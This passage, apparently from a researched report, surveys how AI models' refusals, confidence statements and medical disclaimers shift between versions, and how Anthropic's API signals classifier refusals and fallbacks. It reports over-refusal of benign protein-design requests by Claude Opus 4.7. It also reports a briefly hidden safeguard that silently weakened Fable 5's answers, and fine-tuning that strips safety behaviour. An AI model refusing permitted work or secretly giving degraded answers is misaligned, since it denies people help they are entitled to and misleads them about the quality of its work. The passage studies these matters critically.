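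Zhang and colleagues' method separates the two goals. The student model attempts each question several times without help, and its success rate replaces the teacher's confidence in the training example. Eight attempts per question were enough. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.133 and an accuracy of 70.9% with this change, compared with 0.298 and 66.2% without it. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. On chemistry questions, a version trained on tool use had an ECE of 0.358, compared with 0.599 for ordinary distillation.

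Improving a model in this way also changes what its confidence numbers mean. An operator who had raised the threshold to 95% to compensate for the old version's overconfidence might now send many good answers to review, because the new version reports high confidence less often.

Post-training can also change the meaning of the words a model uses to express uncertainty. Guo and colleagues trained another model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. A missing marker became better evidence that an answer was right, but 41% of wrong answers still lacked it.

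## How refusals change from one version to the next

A refusal can come from a judgement of harm, a lack of knowledge, a safety classifier, or a provider's rule that forbids the answer even when it would harm nobody, as with a long copyrighted text. A user who knew the cause could supply the missing information, reword the request or give up, but the wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models simple text-labelling tasks, often with an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The stated reasons for refusing included missing context, an AI's lack of opinions and the inappropriateness of the task, while some refusals included no reason.

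A refusal rate combines refusals from all these causes, so it can fall a long way while the model stays as cautious as before. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that regularly asks models to repeat the text of Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, which on their face have nothing to do with harm, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%.

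The stated reason for a refusal may be wrong, however. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. The subject, rather than the length, may have caused some of the "too long" refusals.

### 141 prompts at three levels of risk

To learn what a refusal indicates, an evaluator has to know which requests were risky. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins on a computer, a field where researchers increasingly let language models run a chain of tools and where one refusal can stop the whole chain. The prompts form 47 sets of three. Within a set the task stays the same and only the target protein changes:

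- Benign prompts concern human proteins with no biosecurity flag.
- Borderline prompts concern proteins from organisms that require a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens.
- Dual-use prompts, which could serve research or harm, concern toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms.

One set, for example, asks for a molecule that binds to a human receptor, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a bacterial toxin.

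Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to 19 models five times, with the same short system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). Three language models from companies whose models were not in the comparison then sorted most of the answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. An indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a narrower one. The refusal rates below include both direct and indirect refusals.

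Refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its high rate is little evidence that it distinguishes risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. J is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. If a model refuses 90 of 100 risky prompts and 20 of 100 benign ones, its J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the next version refuses 95 of the risky prompts and 60 of the benign ones, its refusal rate on risky prompts rises, but its J drops to 0.35.

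By this measure Grok 4.20 came first, with a J of 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi scored 0.038.

J depends on which prompts count as risky. The dual-use prompts describe plausible research, and a provider may reasonably want its model to help with some of them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests with no stated protective purpose. Using these in place of the dual-use prompts raises the J of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.132 to 0.922. The model recognises openly dangerous requests well, but it mostly does not treat research on dangerous organisms that way.

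### Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

The panel included three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

All three versions received the same prompts, so Weidener and colleagues could compare their answers on 703 matched trials. They first used Cochran's Q test to check whether the three versions refused equally often. The differences were very unlikely to arise by chance (Q = 212.43, with two degrees of freedom). They then compared the versions in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials where two versions disagreed, to check whether the disagreements went mostly in one direction. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on six trials, three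 in each direction. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed from a refusal to an answer.

Five trials of the same prompt are not independent, so it is safer to count prompts than trials. By majority over the five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million.

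Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign and two were borderline. The benign ones are negative flips, because the old version handled legitimate requests that the new version declined. Sixteen of them asked the model to design binding molecules, entirely new proteins or protein sequences. The refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already 100%, so the whole fall in J came from benign prompts.

These figures also show how much the meaning of a refusal changed. Each risk level has the same number of prompts, so about 15% of Opus 4.5's refusals were of benign prompts, compared with 28% of Opus 4.7's. Real research traffic probably contains a much larger share of harmless requests. Suppose 95% of a laboratory's requests resemble the benign prompts and 5% resemble the dual-use ones. Then 14% of Opus 4.5's refusals would be of dual-use requests, compared with only 6% of Opus 4.7's. An answer from either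 version would indicate a benign request, because both refused every dual-use prompt. If the laboratory sent refused requests to a biosafety officer, switching from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 would more than double the officer's workload without catching any more dual-use requests.

Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration, meaning that refusals match risk less closely than before. The benchmark does not include disguised or adversarial requests, so a stricter filter may have benefits that it does not measure. Experts also did not judge whether each borderline refusal was justified.

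Refusals may come from something outside the model's weights. Of the 2,223 refusals across four Claude models, 2,218 received the same reason label, "safety policy", which suggests that they used a few standard messages. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every Claude refusal was returned as content blocked by a filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's "access path", meaning the model plus any filters around it.

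They also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the questions, including one describing the user as a credentialed researcher and one instructing the model to refuse when in doubt. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce this pattern, but so could a firmly trained model. If a filter did cause the jump, Anthropic could reverse it or repeat it under the same model name, because its promise to keep a model ID fixed does not cover safety classifiers. The results date from May 2026, and later updates to the filters or the models may have changed these rates.

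### Audits that found fewer refusals

Other comparisons found that newer models refused less. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested models on 726 prompts, half of them with images, that 26 professional testers had written to draw out harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially fewer outright refusals than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's newer Pixtral model refused slightly less than the older one, but Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused more.

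Some of the refusals lost on these prompts had been useful. Human raters rated each answer for harm, and the share of prompts that drew any harmful content from Claude rose from under 3% to about 20%, though Claude remained the safest family in the test. The size of the rise is uncertain because the published figures conflict. For the GPT models, the rates for each type of prompt imply an increase of about 21 percentage points, while the summary gives 8.

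Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim presented as evolutionary biology. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs, with the explanation that a number would lend the claim credibility. Through the API, the interface for software, the same version returned a score of 25 in all 20 runs. Opus 4.6 later gave a score on the website without objection. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026, and its successor GPT-5.2 Chat never refused. One prompt can't establish a trend, but the difference between website and API results supports Weidener and colleagues' caution about attributing a refusal to the model alone.

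Refusals can also rise and fall within one line of models. *RAW* (2026) reports that GPT-4 refused the riskiest prompts more often in its November 2023 release than in its March 2023 release, and that this increase was partly reversed in the January 2024 release.

Dai and colleagues found unannounced changes in refusal rates. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no articles about abortion to refusing 20% of them, or two articles. Chance could explain much of a change in numbers this small, so the researchers reran several articles 100 times each on GPT-4.1. It explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12 runs. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular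 checks had never recorded a refusal for that article. It never refused the control article, "Skilled worker". The researchers concluded that refusals of abortion articles had probably increased, but one run per article would have been weak evidence of this.

### Stability within model families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that refusals differed more between model families than between generations of one family. On benign prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, the refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it stayed low throughout the Qwen family. The evidence is thin because each family had only a few generations and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of benign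 prompts).

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested the same two Llama models on another task, in which the model rates how offensive a text is while answering as a given kind of person. Llama's refusal rate on this task fell from 76.5% to 6.1%, while the rate for Google's Gemma models rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's refusals had looked stable on ToxiGen, so testing on only one task can miss a large change on another.

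Most of these findings can be true together because a model's refusal rate differs by kind of request, and a provider can tighten its rules on biology while loosening them on politics. The studies also tested different systems. Both groups that used open-weight models ran them without a provider's filters, so they could not have seen the kind of change that Weidener and colleagues suspect in Opus 4.7. Whether refusals look stable also depends on the comparison. Among the models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts ranged from 0.3% to 40.7%. A shift of several points between generations looks small beside that range, but it may be significant for a customer whose work falls in the affected area.

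Researchers could determine how much each explanation matters with a single experiment: send the same biology questions, social topics, adversarial prompts and everyday requests to several successive versions, repeat each one, and record whether the model or a filter refused. For closed models, only the provider or an evaluator with inside access can run each version without its filters.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). A change in how often a model refuses after an update is therefore poor evidence that the new version is safer or more dangerous. Ford and colleagues could report a rise in harmful answers because they had people rate the answers directly.

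### Partial help in place of refusal

OpenAI changed the basis on which its models refuse requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Their example compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. The older model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. It refused because of the intent the wording suggested, so a user could not infer from the refusal that the information itself was prohibited.

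Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose among three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Take some invented scores. A detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

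OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific guidance. If a user openly states an intention to harm, the model should refuse to give even information the policy would otherwise allow.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice the next lowest. From o3 to GPT-5,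 which differ in many other ways, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. OpenAI was studying its own models, but the comparison of two versions that differed only in safety training is good evidence about the training method.

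If the training works as intended, the model now refuses only when it has no safe help to offer or when the user has declared a harmful aim. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence that something is wrong with the request, but an answer is weaker evidence that the request was harmless. Suppose a company uses refusals to find risky requests from its staff, and 100 such requests arrive each month. The old version refuses 80 and answers 20. The new version refuses 20, gives limited help with 70 and fully answers 10. The new version gives fewer dangerous answers, but the company now finds only 20 of the risky requests in its log instead of 80. A program that clears every answered request now clears 80 of them instead of 20. To identify the limited answers, the company has to read them or rely on any separate codes the provider returns.

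Partial answers are common outside OpenAI too. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time and gave partial answers 64% of the time. Half of the 18 frontier models in that analysis refused fewer than half of these prompts and partly answered at least a tenth. These partial answers are hard to interpret because a gap may reflect caution, ignorance or brevity. Judges found a safety-related reason in only about a third of them, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined whether the rest withheld anything dangerous.

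It also makes refusals harder to count over time. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed, or repeated the beginning of a text and stopped. They did not count these responses as refusals, so GPT-5's 1.2% refusal rate leaves out some requests it failed to fulfil. Counting by keywords can instead produce too many refusals. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question opens by apologizing and saying it can't help with the details, then offers safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A detector that looks for an opening apology would count this answer as a refusal, just like o3's one-line reply.

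Developers could give more help while keeping refusals distinct from answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a method that makes refusals more useful without moving the boundary between refusing and answering. Such a method should change the meaning of a refusal less than one that turns refusals into partial answers.

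### The revised Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version as covering every reason the company intended its models to have for refusing. A reader could use that version to interpret what a refusal was supposed to mean.

The 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), firm safety boundaries remain, and a new passage explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants. If models follow that passage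 closely, two people may make a request in the same words and only one of them get help. Refusals would then depend partly on a user's history, so a fixed set of test prompts without that history would miss some of the changes users meet.

The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec is weak evidence that refusals have already changed. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions passage by passage and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Any change in behaviour will arrive with a later model update, and customers will have to look for it there.

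### Customers' own fine-tuning and prompts

Customers can change a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, sometimes without meaning to. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples and found that it would then follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety behaviour, though less. The same year, Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data made Llama models safer, but adding too many made them refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

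The rates in these results are out of date, since the models are three years old and providers have changed their safeguards, but the mechanism is still plausible. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its training examples, and a dataset in which every request gets an answer contains no examples of refusing. Weidener and colleagues cite later work by von Recum and colleagues, which found that the mix of refusals in post-training data strongly correlates with how a deployed model refuses.

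Fine-tuning may also change what causes refusals. A customer's training changes the model's weights, while a provider's separate classifier can stay the same. If the model itself stops refusing, a larger share of the remaining refusals comes from the classifier and follows its rules. The same customer data may also weaken refusals more in one base model version than in another, so a refusal test on the old fine-tuned model is poor evidence of how a new one will behave after the base model changes.

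Changing the prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses, without any training. When Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models moved by at most 7 percentage points, while those of three models from other providers moved by 27 to 87 points, mostly because of the prompt that told them to refuse when in doubt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that asking Qwen1.5-32B to answer as a particular kind of person raised its refusals on the offensiveness task from zero to 17%. Qwen2.5-32B refused nothing on that task with or without the instruction. A customer who had removed such instructions to avoid refusals from the older model could therefore restore them with the newer one, at least for that task.

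## How providers report refusals to software

A program can't reliably recognise a refusal from its wording, so providers also report refusals in fixed fields that software can read. Such a field can keep its name and values while the provider changes which requests trigger it. For example, Anthropic's interface already had a refusal code in 2025, and between May and November 2026 Anthropic changed much of what surrounds it.

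### One declined request

Suppose a company asks Claude Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in its own software, and a safety classifier blocks the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in late 2026, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code web servers send when a request succeeds. The `stop_reason` field, which records why the model stopped, has the value "refusal". If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the list that normally holds the answer is empty. Another field, `stop_details`, gives a category and a short explanation.

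| Category | What the request might do | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, for example through malware | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Breach another part of the usage policy | No |

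The category can also be null, which means the refusal doesn't fit any named category. Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value, so software shouldn't treat it as an error. The explanation is for people to read, and Anthropic may reword it at any time, so a program that searches it for a particular phrase could stop working.

A category names the policy area that triggered the classifier, but it doesn't establish that the request was harmful. Anthropic's warning that legitimate work can trigger a refusal covers every category except `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories to discourage repeated attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three because they had "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. A low volume could mean that the classifier is accurate or only that it flags few requests. Customers still don't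 know what share of `bio` refusals are mistakes.

### When another model answers

The company can ask for a fallback by adding a `fallbacks` setting to its request. It can name up to three other models or choose "default" to let Anthropic pick one based on the refusal category. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so those refusals stand.

If Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, `stop_reason` becomes "end_turn", the usual value for a finished answer, and `stop_details` is null. A program that counts refusals by checking `stop_reason` will therefore miss this one. The record of it is in three other places:

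- The `model` field names Opus 4.8.
- A marker in the content shows which model declined, which one took over and the refusal category.
- A list called `usage.iterations` records every attempt and labels the second one `fallback_message`.

The marker can be missing from later turns even though Opus 4.8 is still answering. After a fallback, Anthropic's system keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and it sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. If the user next asks about a spreadsheet, the question goes to Opus 4.8 and never reaches Fable 5. No model has declined on that turn, so there is no handoff to mark. Anthropic doesn't guarantee sticky routing, so Fable 5 may get a later turn. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), Bricken, Murag and Grace recommend `usage.iterations` as the reliable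 check, because it shows a fallback both on turns where a model declines and on turns sent straight to Opus 4.8.

A single conversation can therefore contain confidence statements from two models under the name the customer requested. How often this happens depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 completed the task. The combination scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone and 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. A customer who measures the calibration of "Fable 5" on similar tasks is measuring a mixture of two models, and Anthropic could change the proportions by adjusting a classifier.

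A single answer can come from two models. When a program receives text as the model writes it, a classifier may interrupt the model partway through, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. A statement such as "I'm 90% sure" at the end may come from Opus 4.8 but concern an argument that Fable 5 began. The first message in the stream names Fable 5, so software has to read the final record to identify which model finished the answer. If the program receives the answer all at once, the fallback model starts over without the partial text.

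Heavy traffic can also turn an answer into a refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal with a suggested model to try directly. A company might therefore see more refusals on a busy afternoon even if its requests and the classifiers haven't changed.

The "default" setting works somewhat like an alias, since Anthropic can change which model takes over. Customers who have tested a particular fallback model can name it instead. According to the system card, after the same block, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the latest Opus model and notify the user, while the API returns a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. Refusal counts from the apps and the API are therefore not comparable.

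### The same code in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic defined the `stop_reason` value "refusal" as Claude declining to respond "due to safety concerns". It had no categories or automatic fallback. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to write their own message for users and to remove or change the refused turn before continuing. As late as May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* showed a response with only `stop_reason`.

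The interface then changed quickly, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and successive versions of its guides show:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic documents `stop_details`, with `cyber`, `bio` and null |
| 2 June | It stops charging for refusals that arrive before any output |
| 9 June | It adds `reasoning_extraction` and optional fallback |
| Later in June | It adds `frontier_llm` |
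| 24 July | It adds the "default" fallback |
| 24 September | It resumes charging in three categories |
| By November | It adds `general_harms` and extends sticky routing to streamed answers |

The value "refusal" stayed the same, but it came to cover more than safety. A `frontier_llm` refusal enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, and a `reasoning_extraction` refusal protects the model's internal reasoning from copying. Anthropic warns that the second often comes from an ordinary prompt, such as one that asks for a "reasoning" field in structured output. A company that began sending every refusal to a safety officer in 2025 might, by late 2026, also be sending the officer cases in which an engineer had only asked the model to show its working.

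The meaning of null has probably narrowed too. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* for June 2026, null covered any refusal outside four named categories. Some of those refusals would presumably now be labeled `general_harms`. The number of null refusals could therefore fall between June and November even if the classifiers blocked the same requests.

### How older code fails

Many of Anthropic's code examples from August 2025 read the answer from the first item in the content list. One of them checks for "refusal" first, and that check still works. Another, which joins long answers delivered in parts, reads the text before checking why the model stopped, so it crashes when a refusal comes back with an empty list.

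The equivalent example in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* doesn't crash, but it hides the refusal. If the response contains no text, the code substitutes an empty string and returns it as the complete response, because the answer wasn't cut off for length. The example is meant to deal with length limits, and the same guide advises developers to check `stop_reason` every time. Anyone who copies the example without adding that check will miss the refusal.

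An empty answer can be dangerous when a program treats it as meaning there is nothing to report. Suppose a company asks a model to list the security flaws in each of 1,000 files, and a classifier blocks 30 requests. The program finds no flaws listed for those 30 files and records them as clean. Files that resemble attack code are more likely to trigger the classifier, so these errors may be concentrated among the files that most need review.

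An empty list isn't a reliable sign of a refusal either. Claude sometimes returns an empty response with the ordinary value "end_turn", usually after receiving tool results, because it treats its turn as complete. A new message asking it to continue may fix that. After a refusal, the same model will usually refuse again, and in three categories Anthropic charges for the repeated attempt.

Turning on fallback can break the older code in a new way. If the classifier acts before the model produces any output, the first item in the content list is the handoff marker, which contains no text. Code that reads the answer from that first item will fail even though Opus 4.8 has answered the question.

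Monitoring that checks for HTTP errors can also miss refusals, because they are returned as successful responses. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, marks a refused item "succeeded". Fallback settings apply to one request at a time, so if a tool makes its own call to a model, that call needs its own setting. Without it, part of an automated job may stop at a refusal while the rest continues on the fallback model. Anthropic advises customers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

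### Refusals the model writes itself

All of this concerns refusals by a classifier. When the model itself declines, the API returns its refusal as ordinary text, according to the late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If a request fails an input check, such as a copyright check, the API returns an HTTP 400 error.

Anthropic's guidance has been inconsistent on this point. On the day Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues wrote that classifier blocks and model refusals both return "refusal" but have different categories. Anthropic's later page is the better guide to current behaviour, but developers can check by sending a few requests that the model itself refuses and no classifier blocks.

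The distinction matters when Anthropic moves a rule from the model's training to a classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks 20 of a company's requests and the old model declines another 80 in its own words. The new version declines the same 100 requests, but a classifier now blocks 70 of them. The company's count of `stop_reason` refusals rises from 20 to 70, although users get no less help. Moving a rule the other way would lower the count, and the company might wrongly conclude that the model had become more permissive.

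### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

A refusal code can only report restrictions that the provider chooses to reveal. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card a safeguard that would operate without notifying the user. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

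The cyber and biology safeguards openly passed requests to another model. For AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional or selected weights. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a later Fortune article, describes the original AI development safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, but the original passage ruled that out.

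Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share might be much larger within those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all of the weakened answers, 30% of their requests would be affected. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that figure.

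For those users, an answer from Fable 5 was no longer necessarily the model's best attempt. A weak answer could result from a difficult question, an ordinary mistake or deliberate interference, and no field in the response would show which. Any confidence the model stated would also be hard to interpret, because users had learned how much to trust it from answers produced without interference. Anthropic reports in the revised system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures of reasoning.

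Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the objections came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal.

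Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in its apps, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Besides its commercial terms and its worry about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, it cited national security in a statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Its example was foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips. A `frontier_llm` refusal can therefore serve several purposes, and the code doesn't show which one applies.

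### The trade-off Anthropic described

Anthropic explained why it originally hid the safeguard in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

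The argument about probing is plausible, because users who see a block know at once that their wording failed and can keep rewording until a request gets through. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch requests that merely resemble forbidden ones, including some legitimate requests. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

But a false positive harms the user more when it is hidden. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers to 3 legitimate requests, while a visible one wrongly blocks 20. Users whose requests are blocked know what happened, and they can use another model or complain. Users who get a weakened answer may rely on it without knowing it. They can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, so Anthropic's low count of false positives would be harder for outsiders to check.

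The extra false positives may also have been partly temporary. By September, Anthropic reported that `frontier_llm` was among the categories with few false positives. This fits its statement that robust visible safeguards take time to build, though Anthropic made the measurement itself.

Critics disagreed about whether the reversal was enough. Willison welcomed the change to visible refusals but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by keeping it secret. For someone interpreting the model's output, the reversal fixed the more serious problem, because a restricted request now produces a signal.

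### OpenAI, Google and the parts software can rely on

OpenAI and Google have reported refusals differently. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a feature that makes answers follow a developer's format, and gave the model's own refusals a separate `refusal` field so that software could detect them. Anthropic returns this kind of refusal as ordinary text. OpenAI used another value, `content_filter`, for output that a filter had cut off. In 2025, Google's Gemini API reported a blocked prompt in one field and an answer stopped for safety in another. These details may have changed, but because of such differences, a customer can't compare refusal counts across providers without checking what each code covers.

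For Anthropic's interface as of late 2026, the following are reasonable choices:

| What the software needs to know | What to use | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a classifier blocked the request | `stop_reason` | HTTP status, an empty answer or the explanation's wording |
| Which policy area was involved | The category, with a default action for null and unfamiliar values | A fixed list of categories |
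| Which model finished the answer | `model` in the completed response | The model requested or the first message in a stream |
| Whether a fallback model answered | `usage.iterations`, together with `stop_reason` | The handoff marker alone |
| Whether the model itself declined | The text of the answer | The absence of a refusal code |

The fallback feature is still in beta, and Anthropic ties its format to a date that the customer sends with each request. In November, requests with the June date still worked and followed some of the older rules. Keeping the same date protects a program from some format changes, but which requests the classifiers block can still change. A customer who relies on refusals to find risky requests still has to measure, for each new version or classifier update, how many refused requests were risky and how many risky requests got an answer.

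## Changes in warnings, risk scores and ratings

How often a model attaches a warning to its answers can change from one version to the next. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted medical disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025.

Their test had 500 questions of the kind people type into search engines, on subjects from drug interactions to mental health. It also had 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin. In early 2025 they sent every item three times to each model that could handle it. A statement counted as a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

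| Year of release | Models tested on text questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These are simple averages over the models released each year, so they partly reflect which models those were. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for about 6.4 of the 7.5 percentage points. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence, and they also show a decline. The rate fell from 57.2% in Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 26.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% in GPT-4 and zero in GPT-4.5.

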